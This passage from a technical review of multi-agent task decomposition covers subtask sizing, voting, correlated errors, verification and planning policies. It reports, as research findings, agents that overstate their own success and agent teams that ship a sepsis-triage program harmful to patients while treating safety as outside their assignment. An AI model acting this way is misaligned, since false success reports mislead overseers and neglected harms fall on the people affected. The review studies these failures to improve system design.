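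The message format also affected the score. On 50 of the questions, a relay of three agents scored 58.1 per cent when the agents passed on prose and 75.2 per cent when they passed on a probability for each answer.

Both proofs are sound, and the ledger results don't contradict them, because the proofs concern the best possible performance with the information available. The single agent has every amount it needs in its context, and an ideal reasoner would look up the right one and ignore the rest. But by the end of a long ledger, gpt-oss-20b gets about seven steps in ten wrong. Whether the proofs apply to a real agent depends on whether it uses a long context as well as a short one, which in Anchan and Sen's model means that λ is zero.

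Tran and Kiela stated this premise and tested what happens without it. They damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B and kept the reasoning limit at 1,000 tokens. The single agent still did better than the chain when they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with blanks or random tokens, but the chain did better at 70 per cent. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. The experimenters set the amount of damage, whereas on a long task it grows with every step, so a designer can't use these results to decide at what length to divide the task.

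Other work treats the theorems the same way. *PACE* (2026), which compares extra agents with extra samples and extra thinking, notes that Tran and Kiela's bound assumes a fixed reasoning budget and a context that does not degrade. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar result and calls it a "sanity check", because a hierarchy is worth having only when something, such as a limited context, makes it impossible or impractical for one agent to see everything.

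Given the theorems, anyone who wants to divide a task still has to show that dividing it helps. If the measured curve is flat over the lengths the task will reach, the theorems apply almost unchanged, and a team that seems to do better has probably had more computation or more information.

### Chains of steps and collections of findings

He concludes that adding tiers of agents never increases the number of findings that reach the final answer, which appears to contradict Anchan and Sen. But the two models describe different work. On the ledger, an agent carries out each transaction once, and the overhead of a handoff is spread over all the steps in a subtask. In a tree of research agents, each extra tier adds another reader that every finding has to get past, and so another chance for it to be lost.

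The conclusion that a second tier never delivers more findings also depends on the curve that He fitted to one kind of research agent. In He's model, the loss to crowding grows with the logarithm of the number of findings an agent reads, so splitting 100 findings between two tiers saves nothing. If the loss grew in proportion to that number, two tiers of ten would lose only a fifth as much as one agent reading 100 (10 + 10 against 100), and a second tier could deliver more findings.

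Experiments on long documents show that splitting can help a great deal when the curve is steeper. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, cut a long input into chunks, gave each chunk to a separate worker and had a manager combine the answers. Theirs is the closest forerunner of Anchan and Sen's model, and it separates three sources of error:

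- task noise, which is what the system loses because no worker sees the connections between chunks
- model noise, which is the confusion that grows with the length of the text a model reads
- aggregator noise, which comes from the manager combining good answers badly.

Task noise corresponds roughly to the handoff loss, and model noise to the curve. Xu and colleagues prove that if a single model's total loss grows faster than in proportion to the input, and the loss per chunk stays bounded, then chunking does better beyond some length, even with a weaker model. A straight-line curve meets the first condition because the single agent's total loss grows with the square of the number of steps.

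They tested chunks of different sizes on inputs of 128,000 tokens. These are the scores of Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, on five of their six tasks. The scores are accuracies except for question answering, which uses F1 (overlap with the correct answer), and summarization, which uses ROUGE (overlap with a reference summary).

| Tokens per chunk | Look up a value | Find the Kth number in a list | Answer questions on a text | Summarise a book | Name a hidden speaker |
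|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 8,000 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 16,000 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 64,000 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| No division | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The three middle tasks do best at an intermediate size, as expected if one kind of loss grows with subtask size and another shrinks. To name the hidden speaker in a script, a model has to combine clues from many scenes, and no way of dividing the text beats reading it whole. The lookup task is the clearest exception to He's rule, because adding a tier of workers raised the score from 0.15 to nearly 1. Workers can pass up a value with a known key much more easily than a finding whose importance they have to judge.

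Dividing a task can also make up for a weaker model. On the list of numbers, Llama scored 0.57 with chunks of 16,000 tokens, while GPT-4o, the strongest model in the test, scored 0.33 on the undivided list. How well this works depends on the planner's instructions to the workers. To find the second-smallest number in the whole list, each worker has to return its two smallest numbers. If each returned only its second-smallest, the manager might never receive the right answer.

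Xu and colleagues chose the chunk size by running a few documents at each candidate size and keeping the size with the best score. They tested this method on question answering and summarising, with three models each. With ten documents per size, they found a best size in five of the six cases, and in the sixth their choice scored 0.14 against a best of 0.15. With three documents per size, they found a best size in only one case. A designer can combine the two methods by using the square root to estimate the size and then trying a few sizes on either side of it, such as three, five and ten transactions for the ledger.

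## Checking, retrying and voting at subtask boundaries

The square-root formula balances handoffs against a growing context and assumes no checks between subtasks. Such checks change the best subtask size even when a long context does no harm.

### One check and one retry

The earlier example had 100 steps that each succeed 99 per cent of the time. If a perfect test follows every subtask and a failed subtask is retried once, a subtask of m steps fails only if both attempts fail, so the whole task succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − 0.99^m)²)^(100/m).

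The table gives the chance of completing the task under three assumptions about handoffs. In the last two columns, each handoff succeeds 98 per cent of the time.

| Steps per subtask (m) | Handoffs never fail | Handoffs can fail, and the test misses it | Handoffs can fail, the test catches it, and the retry gets a new note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| 20 | 0.845 | 0.779 | 0.823 |
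| 10 | 0.912 | 0.761 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.649 | 0.913 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.364 | 0.926 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.134 | 0.916 |

Smaller subtasks are always better if handoffs never fail. When handoffs can fail unnoticed, an intermediate size is best, because splitting the task into single steps requires 99 handoffs, and the chance that all of them succeed is only 13.5 per cent.

In the middle case, if each step fails with a small probability ε, a subtask of m steps fails twice in a row with a probability of roughly (εm)², or ε²m per step. The handoff adds h/m per step. The sum is smallest at m = √h/ε, which is about 14 steps here. A model that makes half as many errors should get subtasks twice as long.

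The success rate depends heavily on what the test covers. In the last column, where the test also catches bad notes, any subtask size from one to five steps gives a success rate above 0.91. On the ledger, comparing the balance with the bank's figure at closing time would catch a note that carried the wrong balance forward, but not one that left out an open hold. The balance stays right until a later entry releases the held money.

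### Voting when there is no test

Often there is nothing to check an intermediate result against. The designer can then have several agents do the same subtask and accept the answer that wins a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies an extreme form of this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models working alone usually failed with more than five or six disks.

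Their system, MAKER, has three parts:

- Each agent makes a single move, so m = 1. It receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position.
- For every move, the system keeps sampling answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. (This k is a number of votes, not the tokens per step of the earlier formulas.)
- The system discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format and draws another, without trying to repair it.

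Suppose that each sample is right with probability p and, as the worst case, that all the wrong samples agree with one another. The right answer then wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). A task of s steps in subtasks of m steps succeeds with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s/m)

When p is 0.99, each vote added to the required lead, k, makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. A task 99 times as long needs only one more vote, so k grows with the logarithm of the task's length. For a 95 per cent chance of a perfect run, k has to be 2 for 100 steps, 3 for 10,000 steps and 4 for a million.

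Voting still adds many more steps than retrying after a good test. On the 100-step task, voting with k = 2 succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the same as a perfect test with at most one retry per step. But the retries add one step on average, while voting adds about 104. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how to combine unreliable solvers, concludes that checking beats voting by orders of magnitude if the checker can tell right answers from wrong ones.

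#### Why the cost rises with subtask size

Two samples of a subtask count as votes for the same answer only if they match at every step. The chance that a sample is right throughout is p^m, and the wrong samples of a long subtask mostly differ from one another, so few samples match at all. If one step costs c, the expected cost of the whole task is about

c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

This cost grows exponentially with m, but slowly at first. With p = 0.99 and k held constant, ten-step subtasks cost 9 per cent more than single steps, 100-step subtasks cost 2.7 times as much, and 1,000-step subtasks cost about 23,000 times as much. The formula is therefore a strong argument against subtasks long enough to contain several errors, but only a weak argument for going all the way down to single steps.

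Under the formula, smaller subtasks don't improve accuracy either. For the same k, larger subtasks do slightly better because there are fewer votes to lose. Meyerson and colleagues point out that their assumption of a single wrong alternative favours larger subtasks. The formula also leaves out any harm from a longer context.

#### The run with 20 disks

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on a random sample of moves and calculated what each would cost. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, and set k to 3. The system discarded answers longer than 750 tokens. It made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, and nearly all the cost came from the first three votes on each move.

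### Why single steps worked on this puzzle

Anchan and Sen calculate that, for a chain this long, both the loss per handoff and the failure rate of each vote must be around one in a million or less. A loss of exactly one in a million per handoff would by itself reduce the chance of a perfect run to 35 per cent.

The puzzle meets this condition because the positions of the 20 disks fit on one line, and the next agent needs only that line and the previous move. The agents vote on the new positions together with the move, so the vote covers the note, as the test does in the last column of the table.

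The agents didn't have to plan, either. The prompt gave them a strategy: if the last move was not with the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The researchers had also decided in advance that a step was one move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of code would solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known procedure, and the puzzle is a good choice for that.

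The ledger has some of these properties. Its note could have a fixed format, and agents could vote on the note and the new balance together. Fixing a software bug has almost none of them, because nobody can list the steps beforehand and two correct repairs rarely match word for word.

Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system should find the steps itself. In a small first experiment, agents repeatedly split a multiplication into two simpler problems and voted on the split, the answers and how to combine them. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini got every product of two five-digit numbers right and 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. But there are well-known ways to split a multiplication, so this is weak evidence about tasks that lack them.

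### When a few steps are much harder than the rest

A much shorter puzzle was enough to defeat the method. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried single steps with voting on Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue pieces at opposite ends of a row have to change places. With 13 pieces of each colour it takes 195 moves, about a five-thousandth of the 20-disk puzzle. The prompt again supplied a strategy. These are the success rates of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025:

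| Method | 11 pieces a side | 12 pieces | 13 pieces | Tokens per attempt with 13 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, no vote | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 million |
| Single steps, voting with a lead of three | 76% | 16% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 7.0 million |

Voting failed in Checkers Jumping because o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time, typically by leaving a piece out of a long run of the same colour. More votes on such a move make the wrong answer more likely to win. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini got no single move wrong more than 8 per cent of the time.

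LEAD, the proposed alternative, gives the model a longer stretch to work on. If the samples for a move disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from the current position and eight from the previous one. The system throws out plans that contradict moves already made, then takes a vote among the remaining plans on the current move. It keeps only that move.

Where the model starts can affect whether it gets a hard move right. On its hardest move in a puzzle with 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that move, 74 per cent of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. On the longer puzzles, it also did better when it chose how many moves to make before restarting than when it restarted after every move.

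This is direct evidence that a subtask can be too small even when the note is complete. How far this generalises is less clear, because the difficulty comes partly from how the puzzle is written down. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces so that a missing one would stand out. They did not test this, but it would use far fewer tokens than LEAD, which used almost five times as many as voting.

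LEAD looks ahead only when samples disagree, so its lookahead can't catch a wrong answer that all the samples share. For the longest puzzle they gave GPT-5.2, Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of samples per move to 70 because smaller groups too often agreed on a wrong answer.

### The floor under a vote

These hard moves are an extreme case of correlated errors, the mistakes that several samples make together. In a simple model by Anchan and Sen, all the samples share one result, right or wrong, with probability ρ, and are otherwise independent. If a single sample fails with probability ε, the vote fails with probability at least ρε, however many samples it uses.

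For a ledger step that fails 5.5 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between samples, that floor is 0.7 per cent. But with the same correlation, the floor could be as high as 3.1 per cent if the shared errors are concentrated in a few steps. Over 100 steps, the lower floor would allow success about half the time and the higher one about 4 per cent of the time. The average correlation is therefore not enough to predict how well voting will work on a long chain.

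Meyerson and colleagues found little correlation between errors before their main run, when they tested 10,000 moves twice and no move was wrong both times. In the full run, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most if errors were independent, but this happened considerably more often when the system accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. Discarding such answers removed many of the shared errors.

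One move still took 18 votes to settle. In the paper's examples of wrong answers, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook the bottom disk for the top one, and made the same illegal move each time. The right answer eventually won, but the run would have failed if this mistake had been the most likely answer on even one move.

#### How strongly models' errors are correlated

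Models' errors are much more alike when the task is to judge something. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes in which 28 models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, programs, and answers that might repeat a common misconception. They estimated the correlation between the voters' underlying tendencies to err, where 0 means independence and 1 means that the voters find the same cases hard.

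For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84, and a majority vote of three was hardly better than a single answer. For open models from different families it was still about 0.6. If each voter is right with probability p and this correlation is ρ, then even an unlimited number of voters will be wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applied to the 100-step task at 99 per cent per step, this puts the limit on voting at 57 per cent success for repeats of one model (ρ = 0.84) and 87 per cent for different models (ρ = 0.6). One sample per step gives 37 per cent, and independent voters would approach 100.

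Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. After allowing for ability and type of task, Li and Hai could not show that models from the same family were more alike than others. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models in which, when two models both erred on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The analysis also found that more accurate models had more similar errors. A designer should therefore compare the candidate models' mistakes on a sample of the actual subtasks.

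*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), from the company Lyzr, applies voting to office work such as processing financial documents and routing customer requests. It divides each job into small actions and has several different models perform each one. A program then groups answers with the same meaning, and the system uses the answer from the largest group. The paper reports a failure rate of 5 per cent for one model and 3.4 per million when the vote can grow to 13 models.

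The figure of 3.4 per million was calculated by assuming that the models' errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.6, the formula above gives a floor of 1.7 per cent, about 5,000 times higher. Errors in extracting a date from a contract may well be less correlated than errors in judging a misconception, but the lower figure is not credible without measuring how often the models fail together.

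Even if voting lowers the error rate, the same tokens might be more useful elsewhere. Anchan and Sen show that a large vote beats a single agent with the same total budget only if the error rate left by mistakes the voters share is lower than the error rate the single agent can't get below by thinking longer.

### Checkers that share the executor's blind spots

A model that checks another model's work has the same problem. Suppose a subtask fails with probability e, the check finds a share q of the failures, and a retry is as good as the first attempt. The failure rate after checking is then

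e(1 − q) + qe²

Anchan and Sen reduce q to allow for errors in the executor and checker that share a cause. A checker that would normally find 80 per cent of failures finds only 40 per cent if, half the time, whatever misled the executor also misleads the checker.

How bad this gets in practice varies. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, cites a study of 14 open models in which 64.5 per cent of a model's own errors survived its own check, although the models caught the same errors when someone else presented them. The table shows what such a check would do for the 100-step task, with handoffs that never fail:

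| Steps per subtask | Check finds every failure | Finds 80% | Finds 35.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.598 | 0.552 | 0.448 |
| 10 | 0.912 | 0.765 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.812 | 0.522 |

With the weakest check, shrinking subtasks from ten steps to one adds about a percentage point, which even a tiny handoff loss would cancel. Errors that the check misses build up at about the same rate however finely the planner divides the task, so a weak check is no reason to make subtasks very small.

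Anchan and Sen suggest, as a plausible but untested idea, that a checker with a fresh context may share fewer failures with the executor than an agent reviewing its own work in the same conversation. *Verification Mirage* (2026) shows that a fresh context does not solve the whole problem. On questions about medical images, models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even with a fresh context and without knowing who had written each answer.

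Repeating the check helps less than one would expect, because the errors that survive the early checks are the ones the checker tends to miss, so each later check catches a smaller share. In an example from Han, half the answers are right at the start and each check catches 70 per cent of the errors. If the checks were independent, 99.8 per cent of the answers that passed five of them would be right. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, the figure is 95.3 per cent, which makes the failure rate about 20 times as high. Repeating the check can't remove errors that the checker never catches, and if the checker also rejects good work, further checks can make the surviving answers worse on average. Han tested the theory only on simulated data.

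A different kind of evidence helps, such as the result of running a program or comparing an account balance with a bank statement. When the only available checkers are models, the designer has to choose how many must approve a result. Li and Hai got most of their improvement over a simple majority by setting that number according to how bad each kind of mistake would be. If passing on a bad result is worse than redoing a good one, the designer should usually require more approvals.

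### Who checks the finished whole

The combined result can still be wrong even if every subtask passes its own check. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied who looks for such failures when many agents share a job. They asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either one agent did everything, or a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave each to a different coder.

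The teams' programs caught fewer cases, by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A program that misses more cases also costs less, so the goals conflict, and the score measures which goal the agents gave up rather than how well they could program.

To find the cause, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, discover that it would harm patients, or try to fix the problem once they had seen it. Some treated it as outside their assignment. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present. Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, and controlling for these three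 behaviours removed 84 per cent of that difference.

That figure comes from a regression, not from an experiment that changed only the amount of testing. The model that read the transcripts also had information about how each program had performed, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

The experiments with different team rules are stronger evidence. Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility. Results improved by 26 points when the manager made one coder responsible for the finished program's safety and let that coder change any file, and by 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone. The specification alone added 15 points, apparently by making the coders more cautious,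 since they did no more testing than before.

On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smaller, at 3 to 17 points. The amount of testing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Naming a responsible agent and writing a specification was again the most reliable remedy, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. All the models came from one company, so other models may need a different remedy. A designer can copy the arrangement by adding just one final subtask that gives a single agent the assembled result, the original goals and the authority to change any part.

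## Dividing in advance or only when an attempt fails

A designer must also decide when the planner divides the task. The planner can write a full plan before the agent acts. The agent can instead choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, as in ReAct. Or the executor can attempt the whole task first, and the planner divides it only if that attempt fails.

These policies assume different amounts of foresight. A full plan assumes that the planner knows what the steps are and how hard they will be for the executor. Deciding step by step assumes neither, but it takes a model call for every action, each with a longer history than the last. Dividing after a failure assumes that the planner can name the parts of a task but can't tell beforehand which are too hard. It also assumes that failures will be detected and will do little harm.

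An agent can often foresee the steps of a task more easily than their difficulty. If it needs a mug from an unfamiliar kitchen, it may see one on the countertop at once or find it in the last cupboard. Difficulty also depends on which executor carries out the steps. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, concludes that no single depth of division suits every executor.

### How ADaPT divides a task

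Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADAPT*, turned the third policy into a short algorithm called ADaPT. Its executor works like ReAct, and its planner writes short plans, usually of three to five subtasks. An ordinary program, the controller, decides which of them to call. It takes a task and a depth, which starts at 1, and follows this procedure:

1. If the depth is over the limit, return "failed".
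2. Have the executor attempt the task and report whether it completed it.
3. If the executor reports failure, ask the planner for subtasks and a rule for combining their results.
4. Run this whole procedure on each subtask, with the depth increased by one.
5. Apply the rule to the subtasks' results to decide whether the task is complete.
6. Return that result.

The rule uses AND and OR to join subtasks. Those joined by AND must all succeed, in order. The controller tries those joined by OR one at a time until one succeeds.

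One of the paper's examples is to put a clean mug on a desk. Suppose that the mug is in a cabinet and the depth limit is 3:

| Depth | Task | Executor's report | What the controller does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put a clean mug on the desk | Failed | Gets a plan: find and take a mug AND clean it AND put it on the desk |
| 2 | Find and take a mug | Failed | Gets a plan: look on the countertop OR in the cabinet OR in the drawer |
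| 3 | Take a mug from the countertop | Failed | Can't divide further, so tries the next alternative |
| 3 | Take a mug from the cabinet | Completed | Skips the drawer and marks "find and take a mug" as complete |
| 2 | Clean the mug in the sink | Completed | Moves on |
| 2 | Put the mug on the desk | Completed | Marks the whole task as complete |

Only the search had to be divided again. A planner working in advance would have had to list every place the mug might be, with the rule (countertop OR cabinet OR drawer) AND clean AND put down, even if the mug was in plain sight.

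The depth limit caps the number of times the executor can run. With three to five subtasks per plan, a limit of 3 allows at most 13 to 31 runs, and a limit of 4 allows at most 40 to 156. If all the places in the plan are empty, the search fails and so does the whole task, because the controller never requests a second plan at the same level.

### Results with GPT-3.5

Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT on three simulated environments: household chores (ALFWorld), crafting objects from Minecraft recipes (TextCraft) and online shopping (WebShop). These success rates are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 was far weaker than current models:

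| Method | ALFWorld | TextCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, deciding step by step | 43.3% | 19% | 32% |
| Full plan, never revised | 43.3% | 27% | 17% |
| Repeated ReAct attempts | 47.8% | 15% | 30% |
| Reflexion, which retries the whole task with notes on its mistakes | 57.5% | 32% | 35% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 52% | 44% |

ADaPT made about as many model calls as the two methods that retry the whole task, so extra calls alone don't explain its lead over them. The evidence is weakest on WebShop, where its 12-point gain over ReAct comes from a single run on 100 shopping requests and could be due to chance.

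On WebShop, the full plan did worse than a simple program that typed the request into the search bar and bought the first result. The plan succeeded 17 per cent of the time, and the program 24 per cent. On the score that gives partial credit for partly suitable purchases, the plan got 27.7 and the program 58.3. This is probably because one failed subtask stopped the rest of the plan, so the agent often bought nothing.

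Full plans work better when the executor can carry out the steps it is given. With better examples in the executor's prompt, the full plan completed 63.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and ReAct completed 56.7 per cent. ADaPT still did best, at 79.8 per cent.

ADaPT also divided harder tasks more. In TextCraft, some objects need ingredients that the agent must craft first. When it succeeded, ADaPT divided to an average depth of 1.9 for recipes with two levels and 2.8 for recipes with three. Its success rate still fell from 78.2 per cent on the two-level recipes to 38.7 per cent on the three-level ones.

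### When the executor wrongly reports success

ADaPT divides a task only if the executor reports failure. Suppose an executor completes 40 per cent of tasks by itself, and dividing the task leads to success in half of the failures it reports. The system then completes 70 per cent of tasks if the executor reports every failure, 55 per cent if it reports half of them, and 40 per cent if it reports none, because no task is divided.

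A false report of success can also lead the controller to divide the wrong subtask. If the executor wrongly reports that it took a mug from the countertop, the controller skips the cabinet where the mug is. The cleaning step then fails, and the controller divides that step, although the mistake was in the search.

Prasad and colleagues compared the success rate the executor reported with its true success rate. The reported rate was only slightly too high on ALFWorld and TextCraft, because the agent either has the object or doesn't. On WebShop it was more than 30 percentage points too high, because a product can match some of a customer's requirements and miss others. The controller therefore often stopped when it should have divided the task further.

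A designer can reduce this problem by using a test, where one exists, instead of the executor's opinion. In the household game, the executor's examples begin with a check that it is carrying the object it needs, which can reveal an earlier false report. The controller could make the same check before it accepts "find and take a mug" as complete, so that it can still try the cabinet if the check fails.

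### Full plans that change after a failure

The full plans in that experiment were at a disadvantage because the planner could not revise them. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. Its full-plan agent writes out all its tool calls at once, and writes a new plan for the remaining work only if a call fails. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, this agent performed as well as one that decided step by step, with between a third and a half of the tokens.

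In one of their examples, an agent is asked whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The agent has to look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent company and compare the two companies. It can write down all four calls before it knows who owns Instagram, because a later call can refer to the result of an earlier one.

Otani and colleagues tested four models on four sets of questions about structured databases and on combinations of HotpotQA questions, which require searching Wikipedia. In 17 of the 20 comparisons, the two policies were within four percentage points of each other. The table includes the largest difference in each direction:

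| Questions | Model | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, step by step | Input tokens, full plan | Input tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro (database) | GPT-4.1-mini | 80.4% | 80.6% | 43,719 | 119,431 |
| KQA Pro (database) | GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| GraphQ (database) | Gemini 3 Flash | 74.9% | 57.7% | 16,021 | 55,958 |
| HotpotQA combinations | Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

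Step-by-step agents read 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens as agents with full plans, partly because they reread the tool descriptions at every call. With full plans, GPT-5-mini wrote about half as much output, but the other three models wrote more.

When Gemini planned one step at a time, it did poorly and often repeated calls. On GraphQ, it made the same call with the same arguments at least twice on 35.8 per cent of questions, but never did so when it wrote full plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that an agent that has to rewrite the rest of its plan is more likely to reconsider its approach than one that only has to choose the next call.

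They also made the tools less forgiving, for example by rejecting field names that were nearly right. In most cases, accuracy fell by similar amounts under both policies, so the step-by-step agents did not generally recover from errors better, even though they saw every result immediately.

However, these tasks suit full plans. The agents had ten worked examples, chosen for their similarity to the question, so the form of the solution was easy to foresee. Failed calls were also easy to detect because they returned no valid result, but a call that returned a plausible wrong answer would not have triggered a new plan. Chen and colleagues say that no one has yet cleanly tested whether the best policy depends on how predictable the environment is.

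### How often to make a new plan

An agent can also make a new plan at regular intervals, whether or not anything has failed. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, varied the interval in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Llama 3.3 70B played 100 games under each policy:

| When the agent plans | Average reward | Output tokens per game |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
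| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps did best, but it gained only about a tenth over never planning and used twenty times as many output tokens. Planning at every step used over three times as many tokens as planning every four and lost most of the gain.

A second environment suggests why. Agents had to find their way through a network in which they could see only nearby points. Those that planned at every step turned back most often, apparently because each new plan changed where they were going. Agents that never planned also turned back often.

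Under Paglieri and colleagues' rule, an agent makes a new plan when the expected improvement outweighs the added tokens, delay and instability. The expected improvement grows as the old plan becomes outdated, and it jumps after a surprise. A broad plan, such as "collect iron, then make a pickaxe", lasts longer than a list of exact moves, but gives the executor less help.

The formula for the best interval between plans has the same form as the one for the best subtask size. If making each new plan adds c to the total loss, and the loss per step grows by d with each step since the last plan, the best interval is about √(2c/d) steps. An agent whose plans go out of date four times as fast should therefore replan twice as often.

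The interval of four steps is specific to one model and game. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network when it never planned or planned roughly once at the start, probably because the task was easy enough without more planning. Designers also can't rely on telling an agent to plan when necessary. Paglieri and colleagues found that models prompted this way tended to plan always or never, so they trained a smaller model to choose when to plan.

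### Choosing the level of detail in advance

ADaPT identifies a subtask as too hard by letting the executor fail at it. To avoid this trial and error, *From Coarse to Fine* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner to predict how much detail a task needs. The system, AdaPlan-H, writes one, two or three versions of the plan, each more detailed than the last.

For "put an apple on the side table", the first version is to find the apple, take it and put it on the table. The second adds the likely places to look. The third has ten steps, starting with the fridge, then the dining tables, the countertop, the sink and finally the rubbish bin.

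Tan and colleagues created training examples by having GPT-4o write five plans for each task at all three levels of detail. An executor running on Llama 3.1 8B tried the plans, and the researchers kept the one with the highest average reward, preferring fewer levels. The planner trained on these choices, so it learned what was difficult for that executor. The researchers acknowledge that another model may need a different level of detail.

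The comparison with fixed levels gives only partial support for adapting. These are average rewards with the same executor:

| Levels of detail | ALFWorld, familiar settings | ALFWorld, new settings | ScienceWorld, familiar settings | ScienceWorld, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | 0.257 | 0.239 | 0.533 | 0.496 |
| Always two | 0.529 | 0.381 | 0.501 | 0.526 |
| Always three | 0.500 | 0.508 | 0.626 | 0.560 |
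| Chosen for each task | 0.543 | 0.590 | 0.588 | 0.553 |

Choosing the level for each task worked best on household chores, but always using three levels worked slightly better on the science experiments. A planner that can't predict difficulty well may therefore do better by giving too much detail than too little, at least with a small executor.

AdaPlan-H changes how detailed the instructions are, but not the size of the subtasks. The same executor carries out the whole task with its full history, so a more detailed plan doesn't give the executor a fresh context.

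### When agents in use delegate

Agents in everyday use seem to follow none of these policies closely. One analysis covered 743,819 tool calls from 8,058 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents. Of the 7,244 sessions with at least one tool call, 563 (7.8 per cent) started a subagent. Those sessions usually started subagents one at a time, and no subagent started another.

If agents divided work because their contexts were filling up, delegation should become more likely as tool results accumulate. This is hard to test by counting tool calls. In a simple comparison, sessions with more tool calls delegate more, but the count includes the subagents' own calls. Counting only the calls before the first subagent reverses the result, because a session that delegates in its third round then counts as short, however long it runs.

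The better analysis looks at every round up to the first delegation and, for each one, uses only what had happened before it. Each doubling of the accumulated tool results multiplied the odds of delegating by 0.969 (95 per cent interval 0.954 to 0.985), so a fuller context made delegation very slightly less likely. Each doubling of the number of rounds reduced the odds much more, by about a third, and agents that delegate mostly do so near the start.

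Part of this pattern may come from differences between sessions. Those that have gone a long time without delegating include many that never would, such as sessions on tasks with no separable parts. There is also some evidence that sessions with long contexts delegate more often. Among sessions with 40 to 160 tool results, 20.7 per cent of those that compacted their context also delegated, compared with 8.7 per cent of the rest. But this comparison doesn't establish whether the compaction or the delegation came first.

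He's yield model, with its costs included, implies that between 0.7 and 11.3 per cent of sessions are large enough for delegation to deliver more findings for the same money. The observed 7.8 per cent falls within this range, but the range is so wide that the match is weak evidence. Even an exact match in the overall share would not show that the sessions that delegate are the ones large enough to benefit.

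An agent that sees two independent searches at the start can still sensibly delegate them without waiting for its context to fill. But for a long chain like the ledger, a designer shouldn't expect the agent to hand off at the right moment by itself. The software can instead count tokens and start a fresh agent at a length chosen from the degradation curve.

### Choosing a policy

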